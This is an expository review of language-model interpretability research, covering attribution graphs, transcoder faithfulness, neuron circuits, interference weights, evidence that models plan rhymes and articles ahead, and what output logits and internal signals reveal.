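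After fixing the groups and labels, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

For the last test, the researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In other swaps, where the new features didn't stand for a US state, those features had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

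The change of answer to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the weakening of features after Dallas is suppressed. With attention frozen, the arithmetic of the graph nearly guarantees that suppressing Dallas will weaken any feature it feeds directly, but the answer also depends on how the rest of the original model responds. The experiments suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, and suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes.

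### How faithful the graphs are

Running the replacement model without error terms is the hardest test of it, because one bad reconstruction can distort all later computation. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its top token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a probability below 80 percent, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The 50 percent figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model.

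Later figures are higher but come from different tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts from its own study of how agents store and retrieve information. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. One example graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

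Adding the error terms brings agreement to 100 percent by construction, so it doesn't show that the corrected model works like the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the features downstream changed in the original model. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. In another test, they made the same small change in both models. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

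Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network that computes a logical function in several steps. The CLT reproduced the network's outputs but represented the computation as a sum of single steps. The training objective favors this because a feature already active in an early layer can write to later layers with little added penalty, whereas an additional feature in a later layer increases the sparsity penalty. In the Dallas example, this could hide the Texas step and make the model appear to rely on the shortcut alone. A graph without intermediate steps is therefore weak evidence that the model takes none.

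Other groups have rebuilt the method on open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint review by researchers from five organizations, which covers the open library Circuit Tracer, another library from EleutherAI and an implementation at Goodfire. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website. The graphs generally made sense, though they had gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders, but not dramatically so. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a task in GPT-2 small whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out, so the method's results could be checked against a known answer.

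The joint review also shows that one measure of fidelity can improve while another gets worse. Further training of a set of GPT-2 transcoders brought the replacement model's output distribution closer to the original's, lowering the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graphs' replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention causes the graphs' largest omission. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why a head attended to that word, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to the token "B" but omitted how the model identified 1945 as correct. Work published in the Transformer Circuits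 Thread in July 2025 adds explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

A graph also includes only active features, although the model's output can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. The researchers found these features by comparing the graph with one for an invented name, Michael Batkin.

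In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

Even a good graph describes a single computation rather than a general procedure. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. However, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review cites separate evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead show a table of digit combinations, perhaps because transcoder training rewards accurate output without preserving the geometry of the activations.

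Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their published examples are successes, so readers can't use them to judge how often the method works.

### Cost during live generation

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,840 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Each model requires this training only once.

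Building each graph then takes computation that grows with the number of active features. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at 235 features per token a complete graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need about 2,350 backward passes. Computing only the most influential nodes reduces that number. During generation, one could also reuse the links among earlier features, because later tokens can't change them. But each new token would still add a couple of hundred features whose incoming links have to be computed. The lenses, by comparison, need only one or two matrix multiplications per layer.

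Reading the graph takes even longer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues write that a trained person can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, before running any experiments to confirm it. So in practice, researchers build graphs after the text is complete, for a few words they have chosen.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, use the model's own neurons as nodes, so they don't need to train a dictionary. They freeze attention weights and normalization scales as before, and treat the curved part of each neuron's response as a fixed factor. They also have to divide the credit between the two readings that a Llama neuron multiplies. If the readings are 2 and 3, the product is 6. Multiplying each reading by its slope gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12, so the method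 halves each amount to bring the total back to 6. A single backward pass then scores every neuron in the model, and the graph has no error terms.

The researchers first tested the method on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should lead to "are" rather than "is". They set every neuron outside the chosen circuit to its average activation and ran the rest of the model normally. A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough to preserve almost the whole margin between the two verbs. Setting those neurons to their averages instead removed almost all of it.

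The researchers then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. The method found 257 neurons with high scores, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the top prediction as expected from its label, except for the group for the word "state". Across 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

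The researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose a steering strength for each, which makes the match less surprising. But a different model and different units gave much the same result, so the Texas step is probably not a product of the CLT. The neuron graphs also fail to account for attention, and they are large. Preserving 80 percent of the margin through links alone took about 100,000 links.

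The two methods may agree partly because they often use the same units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose read and write directions closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these features made up 6 to 37 percent of the dictionary but 58 to 83 percent of feature activations. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40 percent of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. The other features varied more between training runs, so a graph's early nodes may depend on which run produced the transcoder.

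Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only a model's strongest neurons worked worse than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but also trained a simple linear correction for the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder, even though the activations were less accurate. Transcoders are still better at detecting narrow patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the feature chosen as the best detector fired on its phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. If a prediction depends on a specific phrase, a neuron graph may have no node for that phrase.

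### Pooling attributions over a whole answer

Both kinds of graph explain one token, which may be the wrong unit. If the model answers "It is Austin", a graph for the first token explains why it said "It". Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, average a prompt feature's effect over all the tokens of the answer:

effect on answer = (1/T) · sum over the T tokens of (feature's activation × slope of the token's logit)

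The method first subtracts the vocabulary's average logit from each token's logit. If a Texas feature adds 0, 0.3 and 2.7 to the adjusted logits of the answer's three tokens, its effect on the answer is the average, 1. A feature that adds 1 to each of the three also averages 1, so the average can't distinguish a feature that mainly raised the city's logit from one that raised the logits of the whole sentence. The method also counts only features at the prompt's positions, not those that become active while the model writes.

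The method is useful for comparing many answers to one question. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and grouped them both by meaning and by the features behind them. The two groupings often didn't match, because answers with similar meanings could depend on different features and answers with different meanings could depend on similar ones. An attribution graph for one sampled answer may therefore show a route that a paraphrase of the same answer doesn't use. Their combined grouping had the lowest combined error in 94 percent of settings, but this is weak evidence for the method, which was designed to minimize nearly that quantity. They also report that steering with a group's features affected the corresponding answers, which is more relevant evidence.

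### Links that look meaningful and are not

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so one could multiply each feature's write direction by every later feature's read direction to get a permanent map of links, rather than build a graph for each prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of its strongest links led to unrelated concepts.

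Researchers use the term "interference weights" for such by-products of superposition, which are either irrelevant to the model's behavior or harmful to it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt leaves out links between features that are never active together.

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues identified individual interference weights in a trained one-layer language model. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the strongest direct link from "IN" to any output token favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that link affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

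The model gets the right answer by combining scores from several routes. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct route from the current token, "ely" through attention, and "ATION" through the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three routes score fairly highly.

To separate useful links from interference, Turner and colleagues measure two things. A link's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful link has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad:

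effectiveness = ½ · average over text of the variance of a under p

Here *a* is the list of amounts that the link adds to the tokens' logits, and *p* is the model's probability distribution. Suppose a link adds 2 to one token's logit. If the token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 and the effectiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only about 0.002, which is 250 times smaller. The link from "IN" to "utions" also raises the logit of an improbable token, and it has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best links from "IN".

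A link's size did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful. The strongest links for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and led to pieces of Chinese characters, but the strongest links for a feature that responds to the ends of French words were ineffective or harmful and led to Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better indicator because the vast majority of the most effective links were helpful, though helpful and harmful links were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range.

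Removing interference left the model complex. Its 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million when written out as direct links. Deleting the least effective 70 percent of the links raised the loss by only 0.01, from roughly 3.3, but left about 99 million. Nearly half the links in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect the remedy is a better set of units rather than a better filter.

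Restricting the graph to active features doesn't remove the "utions" link, because the link runs from a token that is present to an output that the model scores every time. A graph that targeted "utions" would show a strong link, and the measured strength would be correct for that run. But a graph for a single prompt can't establish whether such a link is part of something the model learned or a side effect of limited space. That depends on how the link behaves across many other texts.

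## Words the model has planned but not yet reached

To complete a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line on a word that rhymes with the first line and also makes sense. It could write the line freely and look for a rhyme at the last moment. Or it could pick the rhyme before starting the line and choose the other words to lead up to it, in which case the last word is planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning:

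1. Forward planning: before the model reaches the word's position, it has a representation of the word that causes it to write the word later.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would still have written "is" as the next word, so "Austin" meets only the first condition.

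### Predictable words and leftover information

A word can be predictable from a model's earlier activations even if the model hasn't planned it. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict "8" from the activations at "2", although the model needs only the latest number to produce the next one.

An activation may help predict later words simply because the information the model needed for the current word is useful for them too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this information breadcrumbs. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is useless for the current token but may be needed later. Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because the error at each token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without this signal, a method they call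 myopic training, and measured how much worse the models became.

The first experiment used a task that requires pre-caching. A small model receives a random number x at each position and usually has to return it, but occasionally has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers instead. Computing ten sines at once is too hard for the model, so it has to compute each one in advance. The ordinary model learned to do this even when the sum came up only 1 percent of the time and about nine in ten of the sines were never used. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

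On English text, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 percent of the benefit of context. In the Pythia family, the increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. However, those models had already been through ordinary training, so the comparison is less well controlled.

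*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In Gemma 2, linear maps that predicted tokens up to five places further ahead relied more on features useful for the current token than on pre-cached features.

Pre-caching differs from planning, though. The sines don't affect any output until the model needs them, so they fail the second condition. Conversely, a planned "accountant" is useful immediately if the next word must be "a" or "an", so even myopic training would reward a model for representing it.

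### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could decode from a single activation of the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and checked whether the model wrote "New York City" there too. In another version, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the coming text. They also trained linear maps, similar to the tuned lens, to predict later tokens directly from the activation.

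The table shows how often each method, at its best layer, matched GPT-J's own prediction.

| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to the later activation | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

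Guessing from pairs of neighboring tokens was less than half as accurate as the trained prompt. But the figures for the two prompts overstate what the activation contains, because Pal and colleagues also gave the model the tokens in between. When the model had to produce "City", its input already included "New York". The linear maps used only the activation, and they became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. The test also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

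None of these figures is evidence of planning, because "York" is easy to predict once the model is about to write "New". In ordinary text, activations seem to hold little information about more distant words. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on large open models from three families. The probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing frequent tokens did.

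### Rhymes in Claude

The best-known evidence for planning comes from the 2025 attribution-graph study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features led to others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

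The researchers then intervened at one position at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green". The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Their graph for the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*).

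In 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line on that word 70 percent of the time. This shows that the model can write a line that ends on a word supplied this way, but not how often it chooses one in advance. Features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

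*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar experiment with the J-lens. Claude followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens readout contained "fight". When the team swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

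The change from "coming" to "morning" suggests that the planned ending influenced an earlier word. If the result had been "coming light", the model might have stored "light", ignored it while writing the rest of the line, and retrieved it for the last word. But the model chose "morning", which the team hadn't inserted, before "light" was in the text, and "morning" leads naturally to "light".

The inserted direction might have raised the score of "morning" just because "morning" and "light" often occur together, without any preparation for the last word. This explanation is less plausible for "like" and "rabbit", which have no special connection in meaning. The best test is a word whose form depends on the planned word's sound or grammar.

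### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", needs "an" before it, so the correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on nouns that need "an" rose with size and exceeded 80 percent only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

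In that model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were already active at "is" and fed features that promote "an". When the researchers set features for the planned nouns to zero, "an" became less likely. When they raised these features to five times their usual strength on sentences the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Doing the same to random features didn't help.

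The direction for "accountant" might overlap with the one for "an". To check, the researchers changed the noun features again but held all other features fixed, which left only the noun features' direct effect on the output. This effect was much weaker than the original one, so most of the original effect passes through other features, such as those that promote "an".

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the answer is 1. They found planning features here too, and "is 1" is less likely to be a single unit. Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

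Maar and colleagues found the same kind of influence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the activations at the end of the question toward a different noun. In every model, this also shifted the choice between "a" and "an". The influence therefore seems to exist in small models, even where it is too weak to produce the right article.

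### Rhymes in open models

For rhymes, Maar and colleagues steered a single token at the end of the first line. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they added

1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in "-ain" − average for lines ending in "-ick")

In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It could also change the words before the rhyme. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B was more likely to end the line "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick" than with "sun and rain", but steering reversed this.

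To find out whether such changes prepare for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. With the first line gone, the model had no word to rhyme with. All the models still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and they produced the new rhyme at similar rates when given the steered lines, which is good evidence of backward planning.

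Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so they carried the rhyme forward. Next, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines and had the models complete each one while still steering toward the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, which suggests that they hadn't written the steered lines to lead up to it.

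According to the graphs, the model usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features detect that it is about to finish and direct attention back to the first line, which carries over the rhyme's sound. But in some couplets, Qwen3 14B had features for a specific rhyme a few words early, for example before "in the night".

The two results are compatible if the models mostly plan a short phrase rather than a whole line. In the example from Maar and colleagues, the change affects only the last few words. The two attention heads they found most important in Gemma 2 9B also usually affect the output only near the end of the line. The difference may also come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small benefit from the preceding words.

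Ma and Rui studied where a model stores the rhyme. Linear probes on activations at the line break could often predict a rhyming word that was on average eight tokens away. The signal was stronger in larger models. They then replaced the activations at one position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line used the new rhyme. The table shows four of the fourteen models.

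| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break. Five attention heads copy information there from the rhyme word, and they accounted for about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the activation at the best single layer. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between this model and the other thirteen is very large. Maar and colleagues also found clear effects at the line break in Gemma 3 27B. They found them in Gemma 2 9B too, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

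The high figures for the last word are weaker evidence of planning. Replacing the activation at "fright" with one from "fear" is much like editing the prompt, and a model that retrieves the rhyme only at the end of the line would respond in the same way. The line break contains no rhyme word, so an effect there shows that the model has carried information about the rhyme forward. But Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results address only the first condition.

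### Distance and model size

The J-lens averages over all later positions, which hides how quickly an activation's influence fades. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured the effect of a small change to an activation separately at each distance in six open models. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter of the immediate effect, and only 3 to 6 percent of it in the deepest layers.

The effect from the middle layers seemed to level off between 12 and 96 tokens, partly because the passages were only 128 tokens long. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the effect in a middle layer of a Qwen model at 96 tokens was 26 percent of its size at 12 tokens, compared with 56 percent in the shorter passages. Beyond 96 tokens, the effect followed a power law, falling by the same factor with each doubling of the distance, with no plateau up to about 1,500 tokens.

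These results are informal. An AI agent ran the experiments, and Elie, who describes the project as outside their expertise, published the results without a full write-up. The experiments also measured average influence over ordinary text, so a rhyme planned at one line break could strongly affect a word eight tokens later and hardly change the average.

How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on what it is writing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and measured how much their activations had in common with later output. For text generated by a formal grammar, the activations were mainly related to the next few tokens. When the models had to find a path through a network, the activations were related to tokens much further ahead. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the later steps changed the earlier ones.

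Most of these studies find more signs of planning in larger models, but size alone isn't enough. Llama 3.1 70B didn't use the information at the line break that the smaller Gemma 3 27B used. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which might reward planning more. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which is consistent with this explanation, but neither study isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

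## What the output probabilities show and what they leave out

When Claude began the second line of its couplet about the soldier, the J-lens readout contained "fight", but the next word was "Prepared". The output probabilities at that point covered candidates for the line's first word, not its last. They are exact, though, while every internal readout is approximate or partial.

### From the distribution to the sampled word

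The sampler may adjust this distribution before drawing a token. One common adjustment is to divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature. If two logits differ by 2, the first token is 7.4 times as probable as the second at T = 1, and 55 times as probable at T = 0.5. Anyone who knows the sampler's settings can calculate the adjusted probabilities exactly.

The sampled token can still differ from the top prediction. If "8" has a probability of 70 percent, an average of three draws in ten give another token. In a long answer, the sampler will almost certainly pick something other than the top token at least once. If the top token has a probability of 90 percent at each of 100 positions, the chance of picking it every time is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

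People who use a commercial model through its API, the interface that other programs connect to, usually see only part of the distribution. Many of these APIs give scores for the 20 most probable tokens, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026).

### Surprisal and entropy

Two quantities summarize the distribution. Surprisal measures how unexpected a particular word was, and entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

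surprisal of a word = −log P(word | context)

entropy = −sum over tokens of P(token) · log P(token)

Surprisal and entropy are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution, so probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼ give an entropy of ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits.

Entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about how to word it. A model that gives "8" and "eight" 50 percent each has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a model that gives "8" and "6" 50 percent each.

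A list of 20 tokens may not be enough to calculate entropy. Suppose the list covers 90 percent of the probability in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The missing 10 percent adds about 2 bits if it is spread evenly over the other tokens, but it could add less than half a bit if only a few tokens share it.

### The probability of a word made of several tokens

For a word of several tokens, the usual method multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. This is equivalent to adding the tokens' surprisals, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) does for Chinese.

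*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) describes a flaw in this method when it is used on English. Most models attach the space between two words to the start of the second word's token. The calculation therefore doesn't require the word to end after " mat", so the probability of " mat" includes texts that continue with "ron" to make "matron".

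Suppose that the token after "I was a" always begins with a space, and that " mat" has a probability of 1 percent. After " mat", "ron" has a probability of 90 percent, and tokens that begin with a space share the other 10 percent. After "matron", tokens that begin with a space have a total probability of 95 percent.

| Word | Usual method | With the end of the word included |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 |
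| matron | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0.009 × 0.95 = 0.00855 |

With the usual method, "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", because its probability is the probability of " mat" multiplied by a number no greater than 1. Including the end of the word makes "matron" more than eight times as probable. The usual probabilities can also add up to more than 1. If the model were certain of " mat" and then of "ron", both words would have a probability of 1.

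Oh and Schuler's correction is

P(word) = product of token probabilities × P(space next | context and word) / P(space next | context)

where "space next" means that the next token begins with a space. The division removes the space before the word, which the previous word's probability now includes. The correction requires no change to the model and hardly any extra computation.

It also moves surprisal from one word to another. If " in" has a probability of 2 percent after " mat", the usual method gives it a surprisal of 5.6 bits, mostly because the model expects "ron", as in "matron". The correction divides by the probability of a space after "mat", which is 0.10. If a space is certain to follow "in", the corrected probability is 0.02 / 0.10 = 20 percent, or 2.3 bits. The other 3.3 bits move to "mat", which rises from 6.6 to 10 bits.

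This matters in research on reading, where surprisal is supposed to predict how long people spend on each word. A reader can see that "mat" has ended, so the model's expectation of "ron" shouldn't raise the next word's surprisal. In one of Oh and Schuler's test sentences, GPT-2 strongly expects a comma after "room", but the next word is "turned". The usual method adds the surprisal from the missing comma to "turned", while the corrected method adds it to "room". In sentences like this, the correction reduced the slowdown that surprisal predicted on the two words after the critical word. The correction also made surprisal a worse predictor of reading times in two large collections of ordinary text.

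Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same error independently. When they repeated two earlier analyses with corrected probabilities, the measured quantities changed significantly but the conclusions didn't. On the two collections where Oh and Schuler found a worse fit, Pimentel and Meister found a slightly better one, a difference that Oh and Schuler attribute to the statistical models used. The correction is necessary for a valid probability, but its effect on the fit to human data is small enough to depend on the choice of statistical model.

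### How much the logits reveal about the activations

The complete list of logits contains almost all the information in the final vector. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token's log-probability is the dot product of the normalized final vector, which has 16,384 entries, and that token's vector in the unembedding matrix, minus a constant shared by all tokens. Someone who knew the unembedding matrix could in principle recover the normalized vector and the constant from 16,385 suitable log-probabilities. They still couldn't recover information that never reached the final vector, such as an intermediate result at an earlier layer or position.

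Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple tested how much can be learned from a much shorter list. They showed three vision-language models artificial scenes of three to ten objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" They trained linear probes to recover properties of the scene from either the residual stream or the logits for the first word of the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions where the object was present.

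| Input to the probe | Object's color | Object's shape | Object's size | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best layer of the residual stream | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 70 logits | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |
| About 550 logits | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Only the 20 highest logits on each question | 48% | 64% | 67% | 1.55 |

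Probes recovered almost nothing about the object from the logits of "yes" and "no", but with about 70 logits they recovered its color as well as they did from the residual stream. Some of the object's properties were easy to recover because they were mentioned in the question, but the probes also did better than chance on properties that weren't. Information about the other objects was harder to recover from the logits.

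Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared the roughly 70 logits with about as many tuned-lens readouts, which cover "yes" and "no" at every layer. The logits revealed at least as much about the object's color, while the lens readouts revealed somewhat more about the rest of the scene. Someone without access to the activations can therefore learn private information about a prompt from the output. Probes that saw only the 20 highest logits beat chance after training on 100 questions and improved little beyond about 5,000.

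A probe needs examples with known answers, and it finds only the property it was trained to find. A person would not learn the size of the cylinder by reading a list of 70 scores. The results also don't show that the model used the size to answer.

### Thinking of citrus fruits while copying a sentence

A model can represent a concept prominently even when its top predictions don't show it. In the citrus experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude was copying a sentence about a painting when "orange" topped the J-lens readout partway through the word "crookedly". "Lemon" sometimes appeared near it, and other layers showed words about the task, such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking".

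When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout at the same token went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven". The model again wrote only the sentence about the painting. The intermediate result came before the final one, which is hard to explain as a simple association with words in the prompt.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers counted a trial as positive if the target concept ranked first in the J-lens readout at any layer and position during the copying. When the model was instructed to think about the concept, a substantial share of trials were positive, and the share was higher in larger models. When it was instructed to ignore the concept, the rate was much lower but still above zero. This criterion gives each trial many chances for a coincidental match, but the rate without an instruction was approximately zero, so coincidence can't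 explain the results.

These rates don't establish that the model deliberately controls what it represents, because mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Instructions such as "Don't think about X" also suppressed the concept less than instructions to ignore it. Whatever the cause, "orange" is in the middle layers but not in a list of likely next tokens. A trained probe might still find traces of it among the low-ranking logits, as in the experiments with images.

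The output can also reflect something the lens doesn't show. In another test, Claude read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked which word came next, it correctly answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens readout. When it was asked which part of speech came next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical property both times.

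### Internal signals of uncertainty

If activations contain information that the output lacks, they might also identify wrong answers better than the output does. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Assigning the scores at random would give an AUROC of about 50 percent.

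*U-Space* subtracts the J-lens directions of words that express certainty from those of words that express doubt, then measures how well the activation at the end of a model's reasoning matches the result. The full score multiplies this internal signal by the average entropy over the reasoning. The table shows AUROC averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Entropy | Internal signal | Both combined |
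|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 66.1% | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 68.9% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Magistral 1.1 | 62.6% | 67.6% | 68.3% |

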